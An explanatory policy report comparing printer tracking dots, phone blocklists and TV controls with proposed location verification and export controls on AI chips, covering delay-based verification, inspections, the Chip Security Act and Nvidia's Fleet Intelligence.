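# Tracing and control features in printers, phones and televisions: what their record suggests for controls on AI chips

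## What are tracing and control features, and why compare them with AI chips?

Manufacturers build tracing and control features into devices so that someone other than the user can learn about the device or limit what it does. A tracing feature reveals which device someone used, where it is or what it did. For example, many colour laser printers add a faint pattern of yellow dots to every page to identify the machine. A control feature stops a device from doing something or lets another person disable it, as when the owner of a stolen phone locks it remotely. Governments and manufacturers have put such features into printers, phones and televisions since the 1980s, sometimes without telling buyers.

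Lawmakers and researchers in the United States now propose similar features for AI chips, mainly to stop smugglers from evading US export controls. Such features have almost no track record in AI chips, but consumer devices have used them for decades. In the debate over these proposals, supporters already point to the security hardware in Apple's iPhone, and both supporters and sceptics bring up the Clipper chip, a US government encryption device of the 1990s.

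### AI chips and their price

An AI chip, or AI accelerator, is a processor built for the large parallel calculations that train and run AI models. The best known are Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, and H200, released in 2024 with more and faster memory. Both belong to Nvidia's Hopper generation, which was followed by Blackwell. The chips sit in data centres, where engineers wire thousands of them together to share one calculation. Gaming graphics cards are similar, and some people use them for AI work, but they lack much of the memory and networking that large models need.

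Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the AI industry, estimates that buyers have paid roughly $25,000 to $30,000 for an H100 or H200, which are Hopper chips, and $33,000 to $42,000 per chip for the GB200, a common form of Blackwell. In late 2025 Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, put Hopper sales outside China at 4 million chips and $100 billion, or $25,000 each, which is at the low end of Epoch's range. Nvidia's customers mostly buy Blackwell chips in racks of 72, and analysts have put the price of a GB200 rack at between $2.6 million and $3.5 million. Nvidia has told customers to expect price increases of more than 15% on systems shipped from early 2027, according to Fortune's *Nvidia customers notified about AI-related price hikes above 15%* (2026).

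Leading AI companies typically train their models on large numbers of chips, in some cases more than 100,000 H100s, according to *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025). At $25,000 each, 100,000 of them cost $2.5 billion, not including buildings or electricity.

### Why the United States restricts their export

More computing power generally lets a developer train a more capable model. Data and algorithms also matter, but people can copy them and send them anywhere, whereas a chip is a physical object that only one owner can have at a time. Very few companies can make one. Nvidia designs most of the leading chips, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them, and TSMC depends on machines from the Dutch firm ASML. O'Gara and colleagues argue that this combination makes hardware an unusually good place to govern AI.

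An export control is a law that forbids, or requires a license for, the sale of certain goods to certain countries or buyers. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the controls on AI chips. Its powers come from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which covers both the first sale abroad and later resales, whether to another country or to another buyer in the same country.

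The US Bureau of Industry and Security imposed the first broad export controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment in October 2022. It tightened them a year later in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), citing China's military modernisation both times. Supporters also make a wider argument about competition. *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that without exports or smuggling the United States would gain 21 to 49 times as much new AI computing power as China in 2026. Unlimited H200 sales to China would shrink that lead to between 1.2 and 6.7 times. Both ranges are wide because the estimates depend heavily on assumptions about Chinese demand and how engineers use the newer chips.

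The rules have tightened and then loosened. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme that sorted countries into tiers. Four months later the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the scheme. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) then relaxed the policy on China itself. Since January 2026, BIS has judged applications to sell China chips of roughly H200 strength or below case by case, instead of presuming refusal. It still presumes refusal for anything stronger. The exporter has to certify that the sale will not delay American orders and that shipments to China will not exceed half of what it ships to US customers. An independent American laboratory also has to test samples.

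A further rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026, deals with Chinese firms that use American chips without importing them. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Morrison Foerster, a seller now needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go into a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or in another country under a US arms embargo. The threshold for "significant" is 12 million points of "total processing performance", a rating that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. About 570 chips at the January rule's performance ceiling would reach it. The same rule formally ended most of the AI Diffusion Rule and added licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. The Commerce Secretary had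 found a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion there, according to Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026).

Diversion means moving a controlled product to a buyer or country for which it was not licensed. It usually begins with a legal sale. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), another Washington think tank, describes one reported case. A smuggler set up a shell company in Malaysia, ordered 2,400 AI chips from a reseller and installed them in a local data centre for inspectors to see. The chips then went to China. Exporters check their buyers against the Entity List, BIS's blacklist of foreign organisations. But a smuggler can register a new company in days for a few thousand dollars, and investigators may need years to expose it.

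According to the CNAS analysts, the difficulty arises because neither a chip's maker nor BIS can reliably tell who holds the chip once it has left the country. They think this is also why the controls are so blunt, since officials who cannot tell good customers from bad ones restrict whole countries. This has led to interest in hardware-enabled mechanisms, which are security functions in or beside a chip that help verify or enforce a rule about it. For instance, a chip might answer signals from trusted servers so that its maker can check roughly where it is. The Chip Security Act, a bill now before Congress, would require exporters to use some form of verification.

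### How a feature comes to be installed

Some features are required by statute or by a regulator acting under one. Congress required the V-chip, which lets parents block television programmes by rating, in American sets through the Telecommunications Act of 1996. Manufacturers or networks agree to add other features under official pressure, though no law compels them. Printer makers adopted identifying marks this way, which is one reason the public took so long to hear about them. Makers also add features by choice, because they expect customers to want them or because the features protect their own business. CNAS's examples include Apple's Secure Enclave, the security hardware that helps keep unauthorised software off iPhones, and the module that many video games use to keep cheats out.

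The categories overlap in practice. Apple introduced Activation Lock, which ties an iPhone to its owner's account, in 2013, while prosecutors in New York and San Francisco were publicly pressing phone makers to add such a feature. The next year, California and Minnesota passed laws requiring one on phones in general. Still, how a feature comes about affects what happens later. People can read a statute, argue over it and challenge it in court, but they can't challenge a quiet agreement until somebody discovers it. A company can drop a feature it added by choice whenever keeping it is no longer worth the trouble.

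All of these routes are open for AI chips. Congress could require a feature by law. BIS could make licences easier to get for makers that install one, and in October 2023 it invited proposals for exempting chips with hardware that limits the training of dangerous models. Nvidia or a rival could also make a chip that can prove its location, expecting it to sell better in countries that BIS distrusts.

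The main consumer cases are these:

| Feature | Device | Year | Who required it | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking dots | Colour laser printers and copiers | 1980s onward | Nobody by statute; makers, by arrangement with governments | Prints a faint pattern that identifies the machine |
| Banknote detection | Colour copiers and image software | 1990s onward | Nobody by statute; central banks, by agreement with makers | Refuses to copy or process an image of a banknote |
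| Shared blocklist | Mobile phones | 2002 (Britain); 2012 agreement (United States) | Networks, under pressure from governments and police | Denies service to a phone whose IMEI, its 15-digit serial number, is on a list of stolen devices |
| Activation Lock | iPhones | 2013 | Apple's own choice | Prevents anyone without the owner's account from reactivating the phone |
| Mandatory remote lock | Smartphones sold in California and Minnesota | Laws of 2014, in force from 2015 | State legislatures | Lets the owner make a stolen phone unusable |
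| Clipper chip | Telephones for encrypted calls | 1993 | The White House, as a voluntary standard | Encrypts calls but leaves government agencies holding the keys |
| Sanchar Saathi app | Smartphones in India | 2025 | India's Department of Telecommunications, by order to makers | Checks a phone's IMEI and lets the owner report and block a lost phone |
| V-chip | Televisions | Act of 1996; all new sets of 13 inches or more from 2000 | Congress and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) | Blocks programmes according to their rating |
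| Broadcast flag | Digital television receivers | Order of 2003 | The FCC | Limits redistribution of a programme that carries a marker in its signal |

Some of these functions depend partly on systems outside the device. A phone carries its IMEI, but the networks keep the blocklist and refuse service to phones on it, so blocking works only on networks that take part. The server-based location checks proposed for AI chips would also depend on outside systems.

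### What counts as circumvention, backlash and effectiveness

Circumvention means defeating or avoiding a feature so that it no longer does its job. Evidence of it includes published demonstrations, prosecutions and open trade in altered devices. A researcher who defeats a feature once in a laboratory shows that it can fail, but showing that it often fails requires figures on ordinary use. Keeping an old device to avoid a requirement also counts as circumvention, because the devices already in use when the requirement begins, known as the installed base, usually lack the feature. The public record probably understates circumvention, because people who profit from it have good reason to keep quiet.

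Backlash here means the withdrawal of a feature, lawsuits over it, lost sales or hostile opinion. Withdrawal and lost sales are the strongest evidence because somebody loses something in each case. Angry commentary takes little effort and may fade in a month. Buyers cannot object to a hidden feature they have never heard of, so years without complaint may not be evidence that they would accept it.

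Effectiveness means a measured change in the harm that a feature targets. Neither the number of devices carrying the feature nor a single arrest is evidence of it. A convincing case needs a count of the harm before and after the feature is introduced, and preferably a comparison with places or devices that lack it, because theft or forgery may have been falling anyway. For AI chips, even which harm to measure is open to dispute. It could be the number of diverted chips, or the computing power available to China's military and its AI companies. A tracking feature might sharply cut the number of diverted chips but reduce that computing power much less, since Chinese firms can also rent computing abroad or buy Chinese-made processors.

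### Limits of the comparison

Printers, phones and televisions cost hundreds of dollars and have millions of owners, most of whom have no interest in defeating the controls on them. AI chips are rare by comparison. High-end data-centre chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced in 2023, by an estimate that O'Gara and colleagues cite, and only a handful of companies train frontier models. Officials could plausibly keep a register of large data centres and inspect them, which they could not do for every phone owner. Chips already in use without controls may also be less of a problem, because Epoch AI puts the typical working life of an AI chip at three to six years. O'Gara and colleagues note that software updates alone might add some functions to existing chips, which was hardly possible for a television bought in 1995.

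The high price of AI chips, by contrast, gives people more reason to defeat controls on them. *Nvidia requires full upfront payment for H200 chips in China, sources say*, a Reuters report carried by The Standard, said Chinese companies had ordered more than 2 million H200s at around $27,000 each, while Nvidia had 700,000 in stock. A phone thief will not spend much to unlock a handset worth a few hundred dollars. Someone holding a thousand diverted H200s has about $27 million of hardware at stake, can afford specialists, and can apply whatever they learn to every chip of the same design.

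Those specialists may work for a government. CNAS warns that makers of commercial security hardware do not usually design it to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical possession of the device, and O'Gara and colleagues want protection against opponents "up to and including state-level actors". None of the consumer features had to meet that standard. The Clipper chip is the closest in subject, but the worry there was access by the purchasers' own government. A consumer feature's success against thieves and amateur forgers is therefore weak evidence that a chip feature would hold up against China. Failures are more informative, since a design that amateurs could beat would be very unlikely to stop a state.

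A hostile state can also push back in ways that consumers cannot. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20, a weakened chip designed for the Chinese market, citing claims that the chip could reveal its location or be shut down remotely. Nvidia denied the allegation. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, treats the episode as an early warning that customers elsewhere may turn to suppliers with fewer American conditions attached. IFP adds that Chinese regulators later banned imports of the H20, ostensibly to promote domestic chips. It is hard to say how much China feared a hidden feature and how much it used the allegation to justify industrial policy, a question that seldom comes up with consumer devices.

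The last difference is that people can use AI chips remotely. A thief has to hold a stolen phone to use it, so a lock on the phone affects the right person. A data centre in Singapore can serve an American university and a Chinese military contractor from the same chips, as CSIS observes, and the chips would be in the same place in both cases.

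## What tracing and control is proposed for AI chips, and how would it work?

Most proposals for AI chips try to establish where a chip is, partly because recent chips already contain much of what a remote check would need. A few would also limit what a chip can do. The leading method for locating a chip, delay-based location verification, measures how long the chip takes to answer a message and calculates the farthest away it could be.

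### Checking location by timing

The chip's maker, or another trusted party, runs "landmark" servers at known places. To check a chip, one of these servers sends it a challenge, a new random number each time so that nobody can pass the check by replaying an old answer. The chip signs the number with its private key, a secret code stored in the hardware, and returns the result. The server checks the signature against the public key on record for that chip and notes how long the exchange took. This signing is a form of attestation, a cryptographically signed statement by a device about its own identity or state.

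The elapsed time limits how far the chip can be from the server. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond, roughly two-thirds of the speed of light in empty space. If the reply arrives 10 milliseconds after the server sent the challenge, the signals have travelled at most about 2,000 km out and back, so the chip is within about 1,000 km of the server. In general, a round trip of *t* milliseconds means the chip is within about 100 × *t* km.

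Suppose a chip is licensed for export to Singapore and the server is there too. Shenzhen is about 2,600 km away, so a chip in Shenzhen would need at least 26 milliseconds to reply over fibre. A 10-millisecond reply therefore rules out Shenzhen and the rest of mainland China. With servers in several cities, the operator can draw a circle around each one based on its reply time, and the chip must be in the area where the circles overlap.

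In practice, replies take longer than the minimum because cables rarely run straight, network equipment adds delay and the chip takes time to compute its signature. Each of these makes the circle larger. An owner who deliberately delays the reply also enlarges the circle, so added delay can only make a chip look farther away than it is. If a chip never replies fast enough to confirm that it is where it should be, an inspector has a reason to visit, although a slow reply doesn't prove that someone has moved the chip.

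The method is too coarse to pick out a building. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology puts its accuracy at about 20 miles (32 km) at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), which takes the figure from Tech Times. A signal covers 32 km and back in about a third of a millisecond, so small timing errors matter a great deal. That accuracy would easily distinguish a chip in Singapore from one in Shenzhen, but not from one in Johor Bahru, the Malaysian city across a narrow strait.

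The location check works only if the private key stays inside the chip, because the timing shows only that some device holding the key is close to the server. If someone extracted the key and used it in another device, the server would measure the distance to that device, and the chip could be anywhere. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, call this the main security issue for location checks and think that chips probably need better protection against tampering first. Giving each chip its own key helps, because extracting a key shared by many chips would undermine the check for all of them.

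The servers and the network could also be weak points. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, warn that an adversary could take over a landmark server or interfere with the timing so that replies arrive sooner than the verifier expects. Interference with the timing is most serious if the verifier judges distance by ordinary internet speeds, which are well below the speed of light. A cautious verifier could assume that signals travel at the speed of light, 300 km per millisecond, which would widen the 10-millisecond circle to 1,500 km but still leave out mainland China. The remedies Avellar and Grunewald propose are a central registry that ties each chip to a declared place and a dense network of servers near the countries where diversion is most likely.

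The check has two further limits even if no one attacks it. It works only when a chip is powered up and connected, so it cannot detect diversion while the chip is in transit or in a warehouse. It also cannot show who is using the chip remotely.

The cost is modest. Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates of under $1 million to develop the firmware (the low-level software built into a device) and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year to run the servers. The top of that range is about the price of 500 H100 chips.

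### Inspections, video and return requests

Avellar, an independent researcher, and Grunewald, of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, confine themselves to methods that could be running within about a year. They rate each for maturity and effectiveness. Their ratings for methods that check location are:

| Method | What happens | Maturity | Effectiveness | Intrusiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
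| Export documentation checks | An auditor traces a sample of chips through shipping and sales papers | Relatively established | Low | Not invasive |
| On-site inspection | Inspectors visit the data centre and look at the chips | Established | High | Invasive |
| Remote video inspection | Fixed cameras show the chips to a distant auditor | Relatively established | Medium | Relatively invasive, for setup only |
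| Video walkthrough | Staff carry a camera around the site on the auditor's instructions | Relatively established | Medium | Relatively invasive |
| Random return request | The owner must hand in particular chips at short notice | Novel | High | Relatively invasive |
| Delay-based verification | Servers time the chip's signed replies | Novel | High | Not invasive |

"Novel" means that existing technology or rules would allow the method, but nobody yet uses it to verify export controls. Two of the three methods rated most effective therefore have no record in this field. The ratings are the authors' judgements rather than measurements. The authors count a method as useful if it makes evasion more expensive, even if some smugglers still get past it.

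During an inspection, BIS officials or outside auditors would check the serial numbers of a random sample of chips against those on record. But BIS lacks good records for most sites. Licence applications and export filings show what a company has shipped in total, but not what is in a given building today. The exception is a class of pre-approved data centres, which must keep inventory logs and report twice a year. Inspectors also have to make sure that the equipment is genuine, because smugglers have allegedly prepared fakes for such visits. Avellar and Grunewald suggest using serial numbers as a first screen and then having a powered-on chip attest to its identity, which would use the same signing function as the timing method.

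Video inspection is cheaper because nobody has to travel. Nuclear inspection offers a precedent: the International Atomic Energy Agency monitors declared material through cameras in tamper-indicating housings. A chip owner, however, could substitute a computer-generated feed. The auditor's main defence is to make unexpected requests, such as telling staff to open a particular rack or hold up a code chosen on the spot.

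Under random return requests, owners would send chips in for inspection instead of receiving a visit from inspectors. BIS would pick serial numbers at random and give the owner perhaps 24 to 48 hours to ship those chips to a nearby US embassy, consulate or commercial office. Officials would check the chips and send them back. A late or missing chip would trigger an investigation. The deadline is short so that an owner would struggle to bring a chip back from China in time.

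A small number of random requests would probably expose a large diversion but miss a small one. If a buyer has diverted a share *f* of its chips and BIS requests *n* of them at random, the chance of picking at least one diverted chip is 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ. Thirty requests would find a missing chip about 96% of the time if a tenth of the chips were missing, but only about 26% of the time if one in a hundred were. The Malaysian shell company that reportedly sent its 2,400 chips on to China would probably have failed the first request.

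Owners would lose little working time. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at the US National Center for Supercomputing Applications, where staff replaced about 0.45% a year because of faults, so data centres already know how to swap chips. The embassies would bear more of the burden, because they would need secure storage and staff who can recognise a swapped label or a replica. Avellar and Grunewald suggest starting in a few high-risk places such as Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. BIS would also need the chip registry, which does not yet exist.

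Avellar and Grunewald propose combining the methods by running timing checks continuously, holding occasional video sessions, and visiting high-risk sites or any site where something looks wrong. They also cover checks on customers and their business, which they rate low to medium, and audits of how much computing a cloud company supplies to each client, which they rate novel and medium. Only the cloud audits would directly address remote use.

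### Controls on what a chip may do

A location check is a tracing feature, so someone still has to act on the result. Other proposals would build the response into the chip.

One proposal is for a chip to run, or run at full speed, only while it holds a valid digital licence, which the maker or a regulator would renew periodically. A smuggled chip would stop working when its licence ran out, even if nobody knew where it was. In 2025 Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and former particle physicist who has designed chips, told Reuters that he planned a bill along these lines. It would direct regulators to write rules for tracking chips and for preventing unlicensed ones from booting up. However, a fault or a dispute over renewal would also stop a lawful owner's chips, which makes this the proposal most like a remote lock on a phone.

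Another idea is to limit how chips connect to one another. Training a large model requires thousands of chips to exchange intermediate results constantly, whereas a chip answering users' questions needs to send and receive little more than text. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of 128 chips with fast links inside the group and very slow links to the outside. Such a group could run a finished model but could not usefully join a large training run. They think this would take only minor changes to existing technology, plus physical access and monitoring, and no one would need to see the owner's code. However, engineers are getting better at training across scattered groups of chips, and Scher and Thiergart warn that several sites with, say, 5,000 chips each might together carry out a large run. They also acknowledge that future rules may have to cover running models as well as their initial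 training, but this limit is designed not to restrict running them.

The most ambitious proposal is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG. A secure processor beside the AI chip would enforce whatever rules the parties had agreed. It might save snapshots of the chip's memory, so that an inspector could confirm the chip was doing the work its owner declared, or control which other chips the AI chip could communicate with. A protective enclosure would destroy the chip if it detected tampering. Scher and Thiergart estimated in November 2024 that engineers could design and test one version in under two years and then fit it to existing chips. They had in mind agreements between rival governments, so the design has to resist tampering by a state that holds the chip.

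None of these three ideas is on Avellar and Grunewald's list of what could be ready in a year.

### The Chip Security Act

The main bill in Congress, the Chip Security Act (H.R. 3447), is about tracing. A bipartisan group of eight lawmakers introduced it in the House on 15 May 2025, as Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025) reported. The Senate version, S. 1705, dates from the same month. As first proposed, the bill would have required chipmakers to include technology to verify a chip's location before exporting it.

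The House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved an amended text of the Chip Security Act on 26 March 2026. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a blog post, quotes the bill's main provisions. Within a year of enactment, the Secretary of Commerce would have to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered chips that companies export, re-export or transfer within a foreign country. The mechanism would have to allow "reliable verification" of whether someone has illegally diverted the chip to a destination of concern. But the duty would apply only "to the maximum extent practicable", and the techniques would have to be feasible and appropriate on the date of enactment.

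The bill defines a mechanism broadly, to include security functions in software, firmware or hardware and also physical measures. The first item on the committee's list is periodic on-site audits or inventories at the approved destination. Delay-based verification is another option. Rehman counts about four options, any one of which would be enough, and the Commerce Department would choose. The department could therefore comply with the law by sending auditors to count chips, without adding a tracing feature to any of them. Supporters tend to describe the bill differently. Senator Elizabeth Warren said at a hearing in December 2026 that exported chips should be "tagged so we can tell what country it goes to".

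Rehman, who has no legal training, objects that "periodic" audits need not be unannounced, and that owners who know the date can prepare for it. This reading seems right, although the quoted wording would also allow the department to require surprise visits. Rehman also notes that the May 2025 version had shorter deadlines, and suspects that industry pressure lengthened them.

CSIS read the early draft as avoiding any suggestion of a kill-switch mandate. The draft prohibited features that could weaken cybersecurity or disable a chip without due process, and left more intrusive measures, such as slowing chips down, to a later study. It also excluded consumer hardware. The central requirement in the committee's text is for verification, so it calls for a way to detect diversion and does not include Foster's proposed block on booting.

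The bill's route into law is the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. In July 2026 lawmakers moved to add it and two other export-control measures to the version for fiscal 2027, and Beijing objected (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). The other two are the AI Overwatch Act, which would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, and the MATCH Act, which concerns chipmaking machines. By mid-October, when *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared the two chambers' texts, the full House had passed its defence bill and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved another. Negotiators then had to produce a single text.

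On 3 December Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, signalled for the first time that he supported including the chip measures in the defence bill, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), which quotes Politico. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported the next day that House and Senate leaders had already agreed and that Scott's was the final approval they needed. It describes the Chip Security Act's requirement as "location tracking or inventory monitoring", which suggests that negotiators have kept the choice between chip features and audits. They had not yet released the final text, and both chambers still had to vote on it. The measures could still be dropped. In 2025 Nvidia lobbied, with White House support, to remove another chip measure, the GAIN AI Act, from that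 year's defence bill. If the new text passes in December 2026 with the committee's deadline intact, the Commerce Department will have until December 2027 to impose the requirement.

### Nvidia's own software

Nvidia has built its own location check. In December 2025 it announced Fleet Intelligence, free software that lets customers monitor their Nvidia chips across data centres. Nvidia pitched it mainly as a maintenance tool for viewing a fleet of chips, watching their health and verifying their integrity cryptographically. The software could also indicate which country a chip was in, using server data and, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026), communication delays. Customers could choose whether to install it.

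An optional tool is of little use against smuggling, because a smuggler can decline it. Nvidia has since moved towards requiring it. In November 2026 Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* relayed a report that cloud providers in the region would have to join a monitoring programme to qualify as official Nvidia partners. On 30 November Nvidia announced that it would require all "neoclouds" (companies whose business is renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin 2026) reported that Nvidia will also continue to check some customers' sites after delivery.

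The announcement came three days before Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was due to testify to the Senate Banking Committee about export controls. Like Apple with Activation Lock, Nvidia acted while officials were pressing it to. Some sellers seem willing to adopt the tool. An executive at International Computer Concepts, an Illinois firm that sells Nvidia systems in Malaysia, told Martin that the firm would use it if that helped its customers get approval for chips, but he worried that the new rules would slow business with honest buyers.

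Nvidia says Fleet Intelligence already covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips. Even if all of them were Hoppers, they would be only about 2.5% of the Hoppers it has sold outside China. The new requirement should raise the number, but Voltgrid News points out that Nvidia has not said when it begins, which chips it covers or what happens to a company that refuses. Nor has Nvidia said whether BIS will see the data outside an audit. As announced, the requirement does not apply to foreign buyers other than neoclouds.

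### Is a location requirement feasible?

The chip industry's main technical argument against the bill is that the technology is not ready. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". The bill's sponsors had said in May 2025 that the technology existed. Foster said then that much of it was already in Nvidia's chips, and independent technical experts interviewed by Reuters agreed.

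Foster also told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia had privately said much the same. When technical safeguards came up in discussions, he said, the company's reaction was "yeah, of course we can do this". The magazine published the interview on 12 November 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026), and noted that his account went further than anything Nvidia had said in public. Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's questions.

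Foster's account is weak evidence on its own, because it is one side's recollection, he acknowledges that Nvidia "never put anything in writing", and he is a cosponsor of the bill. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that he plans to go further in 2027, with legislation that would require a licence to operate advanced chips, verified before a chip could connect. But other evidence supports his account. Avellar and Grunewald report that engineers have built a rudimentary version of delay-based verification on H100 chips, and Nvidia confirmed that it was developing the technology itself. Eighteen days after the interview appeared, Nvidia announced that a whole class of customers would have to use its location tool, which it would be unlikely to do if the tool did not work at all.

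Fleet Intelligence is more fairly described as new and untested. No outside party has checked Nvidia's figures for it, and its use on 100,000 chips, mostly by owners who volunteered, shows little about how it would perform against owners with something to hide. According to Voltgrid News, relaying Tech Times, Nvidia says it supports attestation only on its Blackwell and newer Vera Rubin chips. The H100 prototype suggests that older Hopper chips could do at least a basic version, and Avellar and Grunewald think a firmware update could enable the function, but Nvidia would have to write the update and owners would have to install it. Otherwise, millions of chips already in use would lack the feature.

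If the committee's wording becomes law, the Commerce Department will have to decide much of this dispute. The bill requires only techniques that are feasible on the day it takes effect. Companies that want to avoid tracking could argue that audits meet that test and that a method nobody has shown to work worldwide does not.

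## How do colour printers mark their pages, and what has the marking achieved?

Most colour laser printers and copiers add a pattern of yellow dots to their pages. Each dot is less than a millimetre across, and yellow has so little contrast with white paper that few users notice them. The dots show up under a magnifying glass, or under blue light, which makes them look black. Police who find a forged banknote can use the pattern to identify the machine that printed it.

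### What the dots contain

The best-documented pattern comes from Xerox's DocuColor printers, expensive machines that many copy shops used in the 2000s. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, worked out the code in 2005. According to EFF's *DocuColor Tracking Dot Decoding Guide*, the printer fills the page with copies of a small grid, 15 columns wide and 8 rows high. Each position either has a dot or is blank.

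Each column of dots stands for a number. Seven of its eight positions are worth 64, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1, and the number is the total of those that have dots. For example, a column for 65 has dots in the 64 and 1 positions. Each number gives two decimal digits, so the serial number 00654321 takes four columns, for 00, 65, 43 and 21. Other columns give the date and time of printing.

The eighth position is a check, where the printer adds a dot if the column would otherwise have an even number of dots. The number 65 takes two dots, so the printer adds a third, whereas 21 (16 + 4 + 1) already has three and needs none. The leftmost column checks the rows in the same way. If a reader counts an even number of dots in one row and one column, they misread the position where the two cross.

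Other makers use different patterns, and some encode less information. *The determination of identity and uniqueness of color laser printouts* (Salim and Abdalla, 2019) examined 400 pages from 93 Ricoh machines, collected in Egypt between 2014 and 2018, and found dots on all of them. The pattern measured about 0.6 by 0.7 cm and appeared 216 times on an A4 sheet, so a scrap of paper would probably be enough to read it. Each machine's pattern stayed the same over months and years, and Salim and Abdalla concluded that it encodes the serial number but no date or time. They reported 100% accuracy, but the test was not blind because they already knew which machine had printed each page.

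Inkjet printers don't add the dots, and laser printers usually leave them off black-and-white pages, according to *Decoding Identifying Printer Information* (2007), a set of EFF slides.

### From a page to a customer

In the 1990s the makers supplied police with a program called BITMAP on floppy disks. An investigator scanned the suspect note into an ordinary PC, and the program identified the manufacturer. It apparently could not identify the individual machine, so the investigator wrote to a designated contact at the manufacturer, such as Canon, Xerox or Konica, which identified the copier free of charge. These details come from *Tracking dots in printers*, a blogger's history of the system that relies almost entirely on government documents.

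A printer's serial number must still be linked to a customer. The legal news service OUT-LAW (2005) asked dabs.com, then Britain's leading online computer retailer, whether it could do this. Its spokesperson had not known that printers marked their pages, but she said the company tracked its stock by serial number from warehouse to customer and "we could trace the delivery address".

Records like these lead only to the first buyer. If that buyer has sold the printer, or if it is in a copy shop, police have a place to start asking questions but no suspect. A date and time on the page would help in the copy shop, since the staff might remember or have a record of who was there. The registry that Avellar and Grunewald want for AI chips would serve the same purpose as the retailer's records, and it would also go out of date unless owners had to report resales.

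### A "voluntary arrangement"

In the early 1990s colour copying was spreading from specialist print works to ordinary offices, and central banks feared that people would use it to forge money. The US Bureau of Engraving and Printing, which prints American banknotes, compared colour copying in *Advanced Copier & Printer Technology* with colour television, which had become standard in the 1970s. Makers worried that governments might restrict or ban their copiers if the machines became known as forgers' tools.

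European central banks took the lead through a "Special Study Group" on colour copying, which they later widened to include Japan and North America and called SSG-2. Almost all the makers were Japanese at the time, so the group negotiated with the Japan Business Machine Makers Association (JBMA). The JBMA proposed a "voluntary arrangement" in which each company would put the dots on its machines' output and send the association a list of codes every year, and the association would compile the lists for police. According to *Tracking dots in printers*, the system seems to have started in 1993, and by 1998 some 23 countries were receiving the BITMAP disks.

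Some machines had carried marks before that. Peter Crean of Xerox recalled that his company "went along with it" because the early machines came with the feature already installed, according to Quartz's *Computer printers have been quietly embedding tracking codes in documents for decades*. No American law required the codes, but he said makers kept them because some countries would have refused to import colour copiers without some assurance that police could trace forgers. He thought the United States might have done the same. A German-language Xerox document, quoted in EFF's slides, attributes the marking system on one DocuColor model to the demands of "numerous governments".

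The arrangement was voluntary in that no legislature had voted for it, but a company that declined risked losing its export markets. The central banks also watched for companies that cooperated half-heartedly, and by 1997 SSG-2 was collecting information on which makers were slow to answer police. In 1998 a US government business solicitation went further and stated that "any color printer must include a tracing system". The Associated Press obtained that document in 2004, and the blog post *At CNN, "U.S. offers download of new $50 bill"* (2004) reproduces the passage. The officials who wrote the solicitation saw tracing as a fallback for when a copier failed to recognise a banknote and refuse to copy it.

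Europol, the EU's police agency, then built a central register. Its staff reported early work on one in 2000, and by 2003 they had persuaded the Council of the European Union, where member governments meet, to fund a "BITMAP intelligence centre". The database was to hold decoded marks and investigative data, including personal data on people and companies. The funding document described BITMAP as relying on "an identification of offset processes". Offset is a method commercial presses use to print from plates, so a minister reading that phrase would have been unlikely to guess that it concerned office copiers. The blogger found no sign that elected officials had ever weighed the system's advantages and drawbacks.

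### How the dots became public

The press began reporting on the marks in October 2004, when Dutch authorities were using them to look for counterfeiters who had printed on a Canon machine. Around the same time, Crean told a computer magazine about the dots and compared them to a licence plate. But readers did not learn what information the dots contained, and Xerox maintained that only the US Secret Service, which investigates counterfeiting, could read them.

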